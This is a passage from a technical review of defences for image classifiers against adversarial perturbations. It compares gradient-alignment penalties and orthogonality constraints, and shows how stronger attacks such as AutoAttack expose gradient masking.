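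The penalty is less attractive at 8/255, where two-step PGD without it was slightly better. Training with GradAlign takes about three times as long as plain FGSM training because it needs double backpropagation. Two-step PGD computes three gradients per update instead of two, so it should take only about 1.5 times as long. The success of two-step PGD also shows that Qin and colleagues could have avoided the collapse of their two-step training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion attribute that success to a different learning-rate schedule and better attack steps.

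At 16/255 the penalty is clearly worth the extra computation, because two-step PGD became unreliable. It did not help on ImageNet at 2/255 or 4/255, where plain FGSM training did not collapse.

GradAlign also did not significantly improve robustness when Andriushchenko and Flammarion added it to ordinary, non-adversarial training. The two-pixel classifier shows why. Its gradient always points along the same line, so the GradAlign penalty is zero, yet an attack succeeds once ε exceeds 0.1. In adversarial training, the penalty keeps FGSM accurate, and training on the FGSM examples produces the robustness.

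### Comparing gradients at the full FGSM example

Huang, Menkovski and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Performance Gap between FGSM and PGD Adversarial Training*, combined a CURE-like penalty with FGSM training. If g is the list of signs of the input gradient, they minimise

ℓ(x + εg) + λ‖∇ₓℓ(x + εg) − ∇ₓℓ(x)‖₂.

Unlike CURE, this method computes the second gradient at the full FGSM example, at the edge of the perturbation budget, and also trains the network to classify that example correctly.

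Huang and colleagues had noticed that the gradient difference surged at the moment FGSM training collapsed, and that it stayed small throughout PGD training. With the penalty, FGSM training no longer collapsed. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a ResNet-18 had these accuracies:

| Training | Clean | FGSM | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 84.9% | 90.8% | 9.1% |
| PGD | 74.6% | 50.6% | 44.4% |
| FGSM with penalty | 78.9% | 51.0% | 45.8% |

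The penalty also beat PGD training in five other networks, by 0.6 to 3.7 points, and the gradient difference was smaller in every case. The penalised ResNet-18 had 57.7% accuracy on adversarial examples made on a PGD-trained ResNet-34, compared with 45.8% under direct attack, so that test showed no sign of gradient masking.

The advantage over PGD training probably reflects a weak baseline. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's PGD training reached 50.04% on a similar network under a stronger attack. They also tested nearly the same penalty themselves, adding the squared gradient difference at the full FGSM example to FGSM training. They label it CURE, although the original method has a shorter step and no adversarial examples. They compared it with GradAlign and a gradient-norm penalty, tuning the strength of each:

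| Penalty added to FGSM training | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-norm (squared ℓ2) | 46.69% | 13.64% |
| Gradient-difference | 47.25% | 25.38% |
| GradAlign | 47.58% | 28.88% |

All three penalties prevented collapse at 8/255 and gave similar results, about 3 points behind ten-step PGD training. The penalties differed clearly only at 16/255, where the results with the gradient-norm penalty varied widely from run to run. Andriushchenko and Flammarion think GradAlign did best because it constrains the directions of the gradients but not their lengths.

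The time saved also depends on the baseline. Training for 50 epochs took Huang and colleagues 106 minutes with the penalty and 214 minutes with 20-step PGD. Ten-step PGD should take roughly half as long as 20-step PGD, which would remove most of the difference.

### What each penalty can miss

Four invented loss functions of two pixels show how the penalties differ. The picture is at (0, 0) and the ℓ∞ budget is 0.1. The second column gives the largest increase in loss that any attack can cause, and the others give the penalties before weighting. The gradient difference is squared and taken between the picture and the full FGSM example.

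| Loss | Worst rise | Gradient difference | LLR gap | GradAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10x₁ | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ + 4x₁² | 0.14 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0 |
| x₁ + x₂ + 10(x₁ − x₂)² | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| x₁ + 0.001 cos(1000x₂) | 0.10 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.17 |

The first loss, a steep plane, is the most dangerous of the four, but none of these terms penalises it. Protection against it has to come from LLR's slope term, a gradient-norm penalty, or training on attacked pictures.

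In the second loss, the slope increases along the attack without changing direction. GradAlign misses this. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, give the general reason. For a small step of size α in a direction v, they show that one minus the cosine between the two gradients is approximately

(α²/2) · ‖(Hv)⊥‖² / ‖∇ₓℓ‖²,

where (Hv)⊥ is the part of Hv perpendicular to the gradient. A cosine therefore ignores any change along the gradient and measures the rest relative to the gradient's length. CURE penalises all of Hz, in absolute terms.

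The third loss is straight along the FGSM direction, (1, 1), and bends sharply along (1, −1). FGSM raises it by 0.2, half as much as the best attack. Penalties that check only the FGSM direction, including CURE and Huang and colleagues' version, are zero here. LLR's search can find the bend, and GradAlign's random points usually reveal it.

The last loss has a fine ripple that barely changes its value but turns the gradient by up to 45 degrees. LLR hardly penalises the ripple, because an attacker gains almost nothing from it. GradAlign does penalise it, which can help during training because a ripple can send gradient-based attacks in the wrong direction.

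Of these measures, only LLR's gap directly bounds the error in the first-order estimate. But training relies on a short search for the largest gap, which may miss it, just as a short PGD attack may fail.

### Cheaper substitutes and early warnings

Since 2020, much of the work on single-step training has tried to avoid double backpropagation. Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, simplified GradAlign by aligning the network's scores at the two points instead of its gradients. This halved the training time and gave better results. They then found they could drop the alignment term and keep only the random noise on the picture. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) adapts the LLR gap to the same problem.

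*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes a symptom of the collapse in which some FGSM examples have a lower loss than the original images, even though the attack is meant to raise it. A few of these abnormal examples appear before the collapse, and penalising them prevents it with negligible extra computation.

Teymourian and colleagues also compare input gradients, but use the result as a warning signal instead of a penalty. Single-step training already computes one gradient to make the attack and another to update the weights. Extending the second calculation back to the input gives the cosine between the input gradients before and after the attack step, with little extra computation. In one run on CIFAR-10, this cosine began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged.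 Their method, SORA, shortens the attack step when the cosine falls and lengthens it when the loss is closer to linear.

They also found that a collapsed network overfits to the size of the attack. After training at 8/255, it could resist FGSM at 6/255 but fail at 2/255. The loss therefore rises and falls again along a single attack direction, and comparing only the two ends could miss some of this.

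Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, examined the collapse at finer intervals. Within 100 batches, the cosine between the directions of the training attack and PGD fell from 0.82 to 0.00, and accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11%. Accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. Pan then moved the weights gradually from their running average, which was still robust, to their collapsed values. The training loss changed by no more than 7.5% along the way, while robustness fell by about 70%. The loss on FGSM examples therefore barely penalises the collapse, which would explain why an extra term can help so much.

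Two papers offer other explanations of what the network learns during the collapse. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens the training attack to a backdoor trigger, a hidden pattern that changes a network's behaviour. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that the network almost completely forgets features that several classes share. Neither explanation rules out a role for curvature, since a change in what the network detects could also make its loss more curved.

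Pan's remedy penalises differences between the network's scores on clean and attacked pictures, rather than matching gradients. It also resets the weights to their running average when accuracy under PGD drops on held-out pictures. The method reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, with no collapse in four runs. Without the resets, half of Pan's runs on CIFAR-10 collapsed. GradAlign reached 44.54%, but with a different training recipe, so the penalty accounts for at most part of the gap. The squared difference in scores estimates how steeply the scores change along the attack, so the penalty is closer to a Jacobian penalty than to CURE.

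## Experiments that keep weight matrices near orthogonal

An orthogonality penalty adds little computation to training, because it needs only a few matrix products per layer. It often speeds up training and slightly improves accuracy on clean images. The evidence that it protects against attacks is weaker, because most of the experiments used single-step attacks.

### The Parseval update

Cisse and colleagues follow every ordinary training step with a second step, which pulls the weight matrix W of each hidden layer back towards orthogonality:

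W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW.

The update W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW is one step of gradient descent on the penalty (β/4)‖WWᵀ − I‖_F². It changes the singular values of W but not its singular vectors. A singular value σ becomes (1 + β)σ − βσ³, so a value of 1 stays at 1.

With β = 0.5, a singular value of 1.2 becomes 0.936 after one update and 0.994 after two. At this setting, the update is the Newton–Schulz iteration, a standard way to project a matrix onto the nearest orthogonal one. The projected matrix has the same singular vectors as the original, but all its singular values are 1. The iteration converges if every singular value starts between 0 and √3. Some layers that are orthogonal by construction run a similar projection to convergence each time.

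Cisse and colleagues used a much smaller β of 0.0003 on CIFAR-10, so one update moves a singular value of 1.2 only to about 1.1998. If nothing else changed the weights, the value would take about 940 updates to reach 1.1, or between two and three passes through the training images. The ordinary training steps also change the weights, so the matrix is only approximately orthogonal. In a fully connected network, the singular values still clustered tightly around 1, while ordinary training left them widely spread.

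The mix-up in *Parseval Networks* between WᵀW and WWᵀ does not affect the training, because the update uses the product WWᵀW, and (WWᵀ)W = W(WᵀW). The update pushes every non-zero singular value towards 1, so it leads to orthonormal rows when W has fewer rows than columns, and to orthonormal columns when W has more.

Where residual branches meet, the method takes a weighted average instead of the usual sum, and the network learns the weights. After each training step, the method replaces these weights with the nearest set of non-negative values that add up to 1. For example, weights of 0.9 and 0.5 become 0.7 and 0.3.

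The last layer has ordinary weight decay, a penalty on large weights, instead of an orthogonality constraint, so the Lipschitz constant of the whole network need not be 1.

### Accuracy under a one-step attack

Cisse and colleagues trained wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, and attacked them with FGSM. They measured the attack's size as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, 20·log₁₀(‖x‖/‖δ‖), where x is the picture and δ the perturbation. The perturbation's norm is 1% of the picture's at 40 dB and 2.2% at 33 dB. If pixel values are typically about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, these correspond to ℓ∞ budgets of about 1.3/255 and 2.9/255. The usual budget of 8/255 is a much stronger attack, equivalent to about 24 dB.

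| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | 40 dB | 33 dB | CIFAR-100 clean | 40 dB | 33 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.63% | 76.62% | 67.21% | 79.70% | 44.62% | 34.49% |
| Orthogonality step only | 95.82% | 78.79% | 61.38% | 81.07% | 49.97% | 32.99% |
| Full Parseval | 96.28% | 81.76% | 69.10% | 80.72% | 55.41% | 41.19% |
| FGSM training | 95.49% | 86.75% | 84.87% | 79.23% | 56.71% | 51.78% |
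| FGSM training and full Parseval | 96.08% | 86.89% | 84.53% | 80.19% | 58.86% | 39.56% |

At 40 dB, full Parseval training raised accuracy from 76.62% to 81.76% on CIFAR-10 and from 44.62% to 55.41% on CIFAR-100. The orthogonality step accounts for less than half of each gain, and the weighted averages account for the rest. At 33 dB, the orthogonality step on its own gave lower accuracy than ordinary training on both datasets.

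Training on FGSM examples, which replaced half the images in each batch, did better than Parseval training at both attack sizes. Cisse and colleagues recommend combining the two methods against larger perturbations. But on CIFAR-100 at 33 dB, adding Parseval training to FGSM training lowered accuracy from 51.78% to 39.56%, which is worse than either method alone.

Every success of a one-step attack is a real adversarial example, so accuracy under FGSM is an upper limit on robust accuracy. Robust accuracy may be far lower, as it was for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attacked with both FGSM and PGD. We therefore can't tell from these figures whether Parseval training made the network more robust or made FGSM's single step less accurate.

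The rows for FGSM training are even harder to interpret, because such training is prone to catastrophic overfitting. Xu, Li and Yang (2021), in *An Orthogonal Classifier for Improving the Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, trained a network this way on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. The network had 91.94% accuracy on clean pictures, 96.34% under FGSM and 0% under PGD. Teymourian and colleagues found that an FGSM-trained network on a 100-class subset of ImageNet had 0% accuracy under AutoAttack.

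Qian and Wegman (2018), in *L2-Nonexpansive Neural Networks*, criticised earlier work on Lipschitz constants, including Parseval networks, for reporting robustness under weak attacks or small perturbations. They also considered orthonormal filters stricter than necessary. A matrix with singular values 1 and ½ never amplifies a change, but the orthogonality penalty still pushes the ½ towards 1. Their method only keeps each layer from amplifying changes to its input. They divide each weight matrix W by an upper bound on its spectral norm, the square root of the smaller of r(WᵀW) and r(WWᵀ), where r(M) is the largest sum of absolute values in any row of M. They also add a loss term that widens the gap between the highest score and the next.

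They tested this with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small perturbation over many steps. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ2 budget of 1.5, their constrained network kept 10.1% accuracy whether the attack ran for 1,000 steps or 100,000. An adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues fell from 13.9% at 100 steps to 8.7% after ten runs of 1,000 steps, but it had trained against ℓ∞ attacks, which put it at a disadvantage in this ℓ2 test. The constrained network's clean accuracy was only 79.2%, compared with 95.0% for an ordinary network.

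Both the loss term that widens the gap and the weight constraint improved accuracy under attack. On MNIST, with an ℓ2 budget of 3 and 1,000 attack steps, the full method kept 20.3% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 8.9% without the loss term and to 0% without the weight constraint.

### An orthogonal kernel does not make an orthogonal convolution

A convolutional layer slides a small set of weights, its kernel, across the image. Qian and Wegman describe this as copying every window of the image into its own list of numbers, then multiplying each list by the kernel reshaped into a matrix with one row per filter. The usual orthogonality penalty applies only to this matrix, not to the copying.

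The effect is visible with one filter of width 3 on a one-dimensional signal. Let its weights be (1, 1, 1)/√3. The reshaped kernel is a single row of length one, so the penalty is zero. But the layer's effect depends strongly on the signal:

| Signal | Factor by which the layer scales it |
|---|---|
| Constant: 1, 1, 1, 1, … | 1.73 |
| Alternating: 1, −1, 1, −1, … | 0.58 |
| Repeating: 2, −1, −1, 2, −1, −1, … | 0 |

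A 3×3 filter with every weight equal to ⅓ also passes the test, but it triples the pixel values of a constant image. Ten such layers would multiply them by 59,049.

Cisse and colleagues divide the output by 3 for a 3×3 filter, which prevents the amplification but shrinks other signals too much. For example, a filter with a single weight of 1 only shifts the image and amplifies nothing, but after the division it shrinks every signal to a third of its size. Across many layers, this could also shrink the gaps between class scores, which robustness depends on.

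*Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) instead uses the large matrix that maps the whole input to the whole output. Each row of this matrix holds one filter at one position. For the rows to be orthonormal, every filter must be perpendicular to the other filters and to shifted copies of itself and the others. The filter (1, 1, 1)/√3 fails because its dot product with a copy of itself is ⅔ when the copy is shifted by one place and ⅓ when it is shifted by two. With a single channel, only filters with one non-zero weight meet this condition, but layers with more channels allow a wider choice of filters.

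Wang and colleagues check whether a convolution is orthogonal by convolving its kernel with itself. The result should be the identity matrix at the centre position and zero everywhere else, and their penalty is the squared distance from that target. The penalty on the reshaped kernel applies only to the centre position. The two conditions are the same only when neighbouring windows do not overlap.

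The large matrix can have more rows than columns even when the reshaped kernel has fewer. For example, in a layer with 64 input channels, 128 output channels, 3×3 filters and stride 1, the reshaped kernel has 128 rows and 576 columns, so its rows can be orthonormal. The large matrix has about twice as many rows as columns, so only its columns can be orthonormal. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) also defines orthogonality on the large matrix and chooses between orthonormal rows and columns based on its shape.

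Wang and colleagues examined one layer of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. Their penalty on the whole convolution kept nearly all of the layer's singular values close to 1, but the penalty on the reshaped kernel did not. Clean accuracy was 75.3% without a penalty, 76.5% with the reshaped-kernel penalty and 78.1% with theirs. On ImageNet, their penalty increased training time by 9%, compared with 3% for the simpler reshaped-kernel penalty.

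Wang and colleagues tested robustness only with a black-box attack that changes pixels and keeps the changes that lower the network's confidence. To fool the network on 90% of the pictures, the attack needed 46,000 queries with the penalty and 27,000 without. After the same number of steps, accuracy had fallen to 5.5% with the penalty and 3.5% without. The attack therefore needed more queries against the penalised network, but the outcome hardly changed. They did not try an attack that uses gradients.

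### Training speed and clean accuracy

Parseval networks reached high accuracy in fewer passes through the data than ordinary wide ResNets on both CIFAR datasets. Cisse and colleagues suggest this is because the extra step keeps the weight matrices well conditioned, meaning that they stretch all directions by similar amounts. The step takes negligible time in convolutional networks. It takes more computation in large fully connected layers, so they applied it to a random 30% of the rows at a time.

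Parseval networks also used more of their capacity. In the fourth layer of a fully connected network trained on CIFAR-10, 99% of the variation in the signals lay within 0.5% of the available dimensions after ordinary training, compared with 56% after Parseval training.

In *Laplacian Networks*, Lassance, Gripon and Ortega (2018) confirmed the gain in clean accuracy with ten 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10. When they added random noise to the test images, the most accurate networks were those that combined Parseval training with the paper's own penalty on abrupt changes in the distances between classes. *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020), which tests the same combination, reports signs that Parseval training gives a smaller Lipschitz constant than ordinary training.

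Bansal, Chen and Wang (2018), in *Can We Gain More from Orthogonality Regularizations in Training Deep CNNs?*, compared four penalties. They arrange each reshaped kernel so that every filter is a column of W:

- Soft orthogonality, λ‖WᵀW − I‖_F², is the basic penalty.
- The two-sided penalty adds λ‖WWᵀ − I‖_F², to cover matrices of either shape.
- The coherence penalty is λ times the largest entry of WᵀW − I, so it targets the most similar pair of filters.
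- The spectral penalty is λ times the spectral norm of WᵀW − I, so it targets the direction in which W is furthest from preserving length.

The coherence penalty can be small even when amplification builds up across many filters. Suppose that W has 100 columns of length one and that every pair has a dot product of 0.01. The largest entry of WᵀW − I is only 0.01, but W stretches one direction by a factor of 1.41. The spectral penalty is 0.99 here, before weighting. When W has more columns than rows, however, the spectral norm of WᵀW − I is always at least 1, so singular values below √2 don't affect the spectral penalty.

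Bansal and colleagues measured only clean accuracy and training speed. The test error rates were:

| Penalty | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | ResNeXt, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.16% | 20.50% | 18.53% |
| Soft orthogonality | 3.76% | 18.56% | 17.59% |
| Two-sided | 3.86% | 18.21% | 19.78% |
| Coherence | 3.68% | 18.90% | 17.62% |
| Spectral | 3.60% | 18.19% | 16.99% |

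The spectral penalty did best in all three columns, while the two-sided penalty sometimes did worse than no penalty. Wang and colleagues point out that ‖WWᵀ − I‖_F² and ‖WᵀW − I‖_F² differ only by a constant, so they have the same gradient. The two-sided penalty is therefore soft orthogonality with λ doubled, and the extra strength is a more likely cause of the poor results. The mathematics does not support the explanation given by Bansal and colleagues, who conclude that orthogonality between the rows of W is less useful than between its columns.

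On ImageNet, the spectral penalty lowered the top-five error of a ResNet-34 from 9.84% to 8.32%. Most of this gain may come from a weak baseline, since Wang and colleagues list an error of 8.58% for the same network without a penalty.

All four penalties helped most at the start of training. Later their effect became negligible or slightly harmful, so Bansal and colleagues reduced λ in stages and set it to zero after 120 passes through the data. This schedule suits clean accuracy, but nothing keeps the matrices near orthogonal after that. A defence that relies on a small Lipschitz constant needs the constraint to hold in the finished network.

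### A fixed orthogonal final layer

Xu and colleagues made only the final layer orthogonal and fixed its weights before training. They built the matrix by repeatedly combining smaller blocks, starting from a single number. Every entry has the same absolute value, and the columns, one for each class, are perpendicular and equally long. The rest of the network learns to place each image's features close to the column for its class.

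With training on clean pictures only, this gave striking results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Training | Clean | 20-step PGD | DeepFool | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.27% | 0.00% | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| Orthogonal final layer | 92.62% | 78.68% | 32.22% | 0.00% |
| PGD adversarial training | 79.42% | 48.44% | 48.70% | 42.99% |
| Orthogonal final layer and adversarial examples | 80.43% | 48.83% | 51.31% | 44.15% |

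The fall from 78.68% under PGD to zero under AutoAttack is a clear case of gradient masking. An orthogonal final layer keeps the weight columns for different classes far apart, but it does not limit how far a small change to the image can move the features. Xu and colleagues suggest the version trained on clean images as a temporary defence where computation is scarce, but its AutoAttack result gives no reason to use it against an attacker who can inspect the network. When they also trained on adversarial examples, the method beat PGD adversarial training by 1.2 points under AutoAttack.

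### The condition-number argument

Singh, Sinha and Krishnamurthy (2018), in *Neural Networks in Adversarial Setting and Ill-Conditioned Weight Space*, justify orthogonality differently. The condition number κ of a matrix is its largest singular value divided by its smallest, and it equals 1 for an orthogonal matrix. For an invertible matrix W, a change δ in the input x satisfies

‖Wδ‖/‖Wx‖ ≤ κ · ‖δ‖/‖x‖.

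A low condition number therefore keeps a relatively small change in the input relatively small in the output.

A low condition number κ does not guarantee robustness, because a classifier's answer depends on differences between scores, and these may be tiny compared with the scores. For example, suppose a classifier reports which of two pixels is brighter. Its matrix is the identity, which has κ = 1, but changing each pixel by just over 0.01 can reverse its answer for the picture (0.51, 0.49). A high condition number can also be harmless, because shrinking inputs along a direction that doesn't affect the answer raises κ without helping an attacker.

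Singh and colleagues added an orthogonality penalty on normalised weights to small networks. In a convolutional network on MNIST, the penalty lowered the highest condition number of any layer from 17.6 to 3.7. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, it raised accuracy from 79.1% to 87.6% under FGSM and from 20.5% to 46.4% under a six-step version of the attack, so the gain is not limited to the single-step attack. But at a budget of 0.15, a nine-step attack left only 3.2% accuracy with the penalty and 0.7% without it. On Fashion-MNIST at 0.1, the six-step attack left 3.1% with the penalty and 1.7% without it.

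With an attack budget of 0.3, accuracy under FGSM was 87.3% after adversarial training with FGSM and 2.4% after ordinary training. But adversarial training also raised the highest condition number to 121.8, which would be expected to fall if poor conditioning were the main cause of vulnerability.

For networks trained with both adversarial training and the penalty, accuracy under FGSM rose from 96.6% at a perturbation budget of 0.1 to 97.9% at 0.3. An attacker with the larger budget can also use any smaller perturbation, so true robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget. FGSM must therefore have missed some adversarial examples. Singh and colleagues did not report multi-step attacks on these networks.

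### Compressed networks

Schotthöfer, Yang and Schnake (2025), in *Dynamical Low-Rank Compression of Neural Networks with Robustness under Adversarial Attacks*, use the condition number to repair damage from compression. They replace each large weight matrix with a product USVᵀ, where U and V have orthonormal columns and S is a small r × r matrix. Because U and V preserve length, the non-zero singular values of the product are those of S. In one layer of VGG16, a 16-layer convolutional network, compression raised the condition number from 1.97 to 3.38.

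Their penalty acts only on S:

β‖SᵀS − α²I‖_F, where α² = ‖S‖_F²/r.

The number α² is the average squared singular value, so the penalty is zero whenever all the singular values are equal, whatever their size. For example, the penalty is zero for a matrix that multiplies every vector by 5. The method therefore controls the condition number but does not limit the Lipschitz constant.

Schotthöfer and colleagues prove that κ is at most exp(R/(√2·σ²)), where R is the penalty before weighting and σ is the smallest singular value. The bound is informative when the singular values are already similar. For values of 1.1 and 0.9, the bound is 1.28 and κ is 1.22, but for values of 2 and ½, the bound is about 1,800 and κ is 4.

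They tested three attacks. What they call ℓ2-FGSM takes one step along the gradient, scaled so that the most sensitive input value changes by ε. The other values change by less, so this attack is usually weaker than ordinary FGSM at the same ε. Jitter and Mixup each take five steps. Jitter adds random noise to the network's output probabilities, and Mixup uses darkened copies of the picture. The table shows average accuracies for VGG16 over ten training runs, on a set of aerial photographs and on CIFAR-10. The compressed networks had about 95% fewer parameters than the full ones.

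| Test | Full network | Compressed | Compressed with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerial, clean | 94.40% | 93.92% | 94.61% |
| Aerial, ℓ2-FGSM, ε = 0.1 | 76.40% | 72.41% | 78.68% |
| Aerial, ℓ2-FGSM, ε = 0.3 | 54.96% | 43.39% | 53.30% |
| Aerial, Jitter, ε = 0.045 | 85.05% | 67.41% | 79.81% |
| CIFAR-10, clean | 89.82% | 89.23% | 89.49% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2-FGSM, ε = 0.3 | 34.97% | 28.74% | 32.77% |
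| CIFAR-10, Jitter, ε = 0.045 | 73.54% | 66.21% | 69.93% |
| CIFAR-10, Mixup, ε = 0.75 | 16.12% | 38.98% | 81.26% |

Under ℓ2-FGSM and Jitter attacks, the penalty recovered much of the accuracy lost to compression and barely changed clean accuracy. The comparison slightly favours the penalty, because Schotthöfer and colleagues show results for the strength β that worked best against each attack.

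The 81.26% under Mixup cannot reflect real robustness, because the same β gave only 32.77% under ℓ2-FGSM at ε = 0.3, and every perturbation that succeeded there is also within the Mixup budget of 0.75. The Mixup attack therefore missed many adversarial examples that a single gradient step could find. Schotthöfer and colleagues report no results under PGD or AutoAttack, although AutoAttack was by then, as Yu and colleagues put it, a standard for evaluating robustness.

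The penalty also helped without compression, but only at some strengths. On the full VGG16 with aerial photographs, β = 0.1 raised accuracy under ℓ2-FGSM at ε = 0.1 from 76.40% to 86.32%, while β = 0.01 lowered it to 72.72%.

In a black-box test, the attacker made adversarial examples on the full network and used them against the compressed networks. At ε = 1, the compressed VGG16 kept 76.00% accuracy without the penalty and 84.76% with it. Most of this protection comes from the difference between the two networks' weights, and an attacker who obtained the compressed network could bypass this protection by computing gradients on that network.

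## Re-testing the penalties with stronger attacks

Most of the robust accuracies above come from attacks that each defence's designers chose and tuned. Other researchers later attacked several published networks with stronger methods, or trained new networks with the same penalties. Two methods that control how the input gradient changes lost at most about 3 percentage points of robust accuracy. A plain orthogonality penalty left a CIFAR-10 network with almost no robustness, and the robust accuracy of a method that trains the gradients to look like pictures fell to 0.26%.

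### Gradient masking and its warning signs

Gradient masking can occur when the input gradient vanishes, does not exist or points the wrong way. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine papers from a leading machine-learning conference that claimed robustness against an attacker with full access to the network, without proving it. Seven of the methods relied on masking, and new attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partly. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training withstood the attacks, with 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 (about 8/255).

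One of the broken defences, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient with respect to the pixel is useless. Combined with adversarial training, this defence kept 80% accuracy under its designers' attack. Perturbations made on a different network lowered accuracy to 67%, even though an attacker who knows less about the network should not do better.

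Athalye and colleagues then used the real encoding on the forward pass, but replaced it with a smooth ramp on the backward pass to compute gradients. Accuracy fell to 30%, well below that of adversarial training alone. The encoding had made the network less robust, because the network had trained against an attack that was too weak.

They list five signs of masking:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an attack with many steps.
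- A black-box attack succeeds more often than one that uses the network's own gradients.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some pictures. Such an attacker could swap in a picture of another class, so true accuracy is zero.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

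A network can pass all five checks and still have masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues therefore recommend finishing with an adaptive attack, one designed with full knowledge of the completed defence.

### Why gradient penalties drew suspicion

None of the nine papers proposed a gradient or orthogonality penalty, but a gradient-norm penalty shrinks the gradient that most attacks follow. The loss may then be flat throughout the perturbation budget, which is real robustness, or flat only at the original image, which can happen when a network simply scales up its scores. A gradient-difference penalty has the same weakness, because the difference between two zero gradients is zero.

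Rounding makes this worse. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct class. With two classes and 32-bit arithmetic, p rounds to exactly 1 once the correct class's score leads the other by about 17. If the two-pixel classifier multiplied its scores by 25, its lead at the original picture would rise from 0.7 to 17.5. The computed gradient would be zero and FGSM would return the picture unchanged, although an ℓ∞ perturbation slightly larger than 0.1 would still change the answer.

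Croce and Hein found this in a published CIFAR-10 network whose computed gradient was zero at almost every pixel. Dividing its scores by a constant, which changes none of its answers, was enough to make PGD much more effective. AutoAttack's second loss, which ignores such rescaling, depends on the ratio

(correct score − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

Multiplying all the scores by ten leaves the ratio unchanged, so scores of 6, 4 and 1 give 0.4, as do scores of 60, 40 and 10. The attack changes the input to push this ratio below zero. On the same network, accuracy was 79.67% under the cross-entropy attack and 41.16% under a version of the ratio attack that targets specific wrong classes.

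### AutoAttack on the published networks

Croce and Hein attacked the networks that the designers of each defence had released or supplied, and retrained the others with the designers' code. Their version of PGD starts with steps twice as large as the budget, to explore widely. At set checkpoints it halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, and it resumes from the best point so far. The results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 include two networks trained with CURE, the gradient-difference penalty, and one with LLR, which penalises the loss for departing from a straight line:

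| Training | Clean | Originally reported | Cross-entropy attack | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CURE, wide ResNet | 83.11% | 41.4% | 41.72% | 47.69% | 38.50% |
| CURE, ResNet-18 | 80.41% | 36.3% | 36.65% | 43.46% | 33.70% |
| LLR | 86.28% | 52.81% | 55.70% | 60.01% | 52.84% |
| JARN | 93.79% | 15.5% | 2.06% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
| Adversarial | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |

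The adversarially trained network is from Mądry and colleagues. Chan and colleagues published JARN (Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks) in 2020. It trains the network's Jacobian to look like an image.

CURE's accuracy under attack fell by about 3 points, about as much as adversarial training's. The cross-entropy attack did not beat the original 20-step PGD attack on either CURE network, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had measured robustness to that kind of attack accurately. The drop came from an attack that used the ratio loss and targeted nine wrong classes in turn. That attack alone reduced the two networks' accuracy to 38.50% and 33.70%.

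LLR was the only one of the 49 networks whose accuracy did not fall below its published figure under AutoAttack; it was 0.03 points higher. Qin and colleagues had already used a test that took far more computation, with 200 steps and 180 restarts. LLR's lead of almost 9 points over the adversarially trained network is partly due to that network's age, since a later adversarially trained network reached 53.42% in the same re-test.

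Square Attack, which uses no gradients, had a success rate 7 to 10 points lower than the best gradient-based attack against both methods. The gap was similar for adversarial training, at about 9 points. If the penalties had only hidden the gradients, Square Attack should have done better relative to the gradient-based attacks.

When a defence does mask its gradients, an attack that doesn't use them can be stronger than one that does. The k-winners-take-all defence keeps only the largest signals in each layer, which makes the gradient jump constantly. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, reduced the defence's accuracy to 20.44%, while the best gradient-based attack reduced it to 32.34%. The accuracy originally reported for the defence was 52.4%.

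JARN failed for a different reason. The cross-entropy attack alone reduced its accuracy to 2.06%, while Square Attack left it at 71.43%. JARN's gradients were therefore very useful for finding adversarial examples, and the original figure of 15.5% most likely came from too weak a gradient attack. A researcher who tested JARN only with Square Attack, believing gradient-free attacks to be safer, would have greatly overestimated its robustness.

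The bounds described earlier suggest why CURE and LLR survived the stronger attacks and JARN did not. CURE penalises growth in the slope, and LLR penalises both that growth and the slope itself. JARN trains the gradient to look like an image, which limits neither, because the gradient can grow a thousandfold and still look like an image. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues did gain some robustness by aligning gradients with edges, so training gradients to look a certain way can help, but JARN shows that it does not always do so.

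### Seven networks trained in one setting

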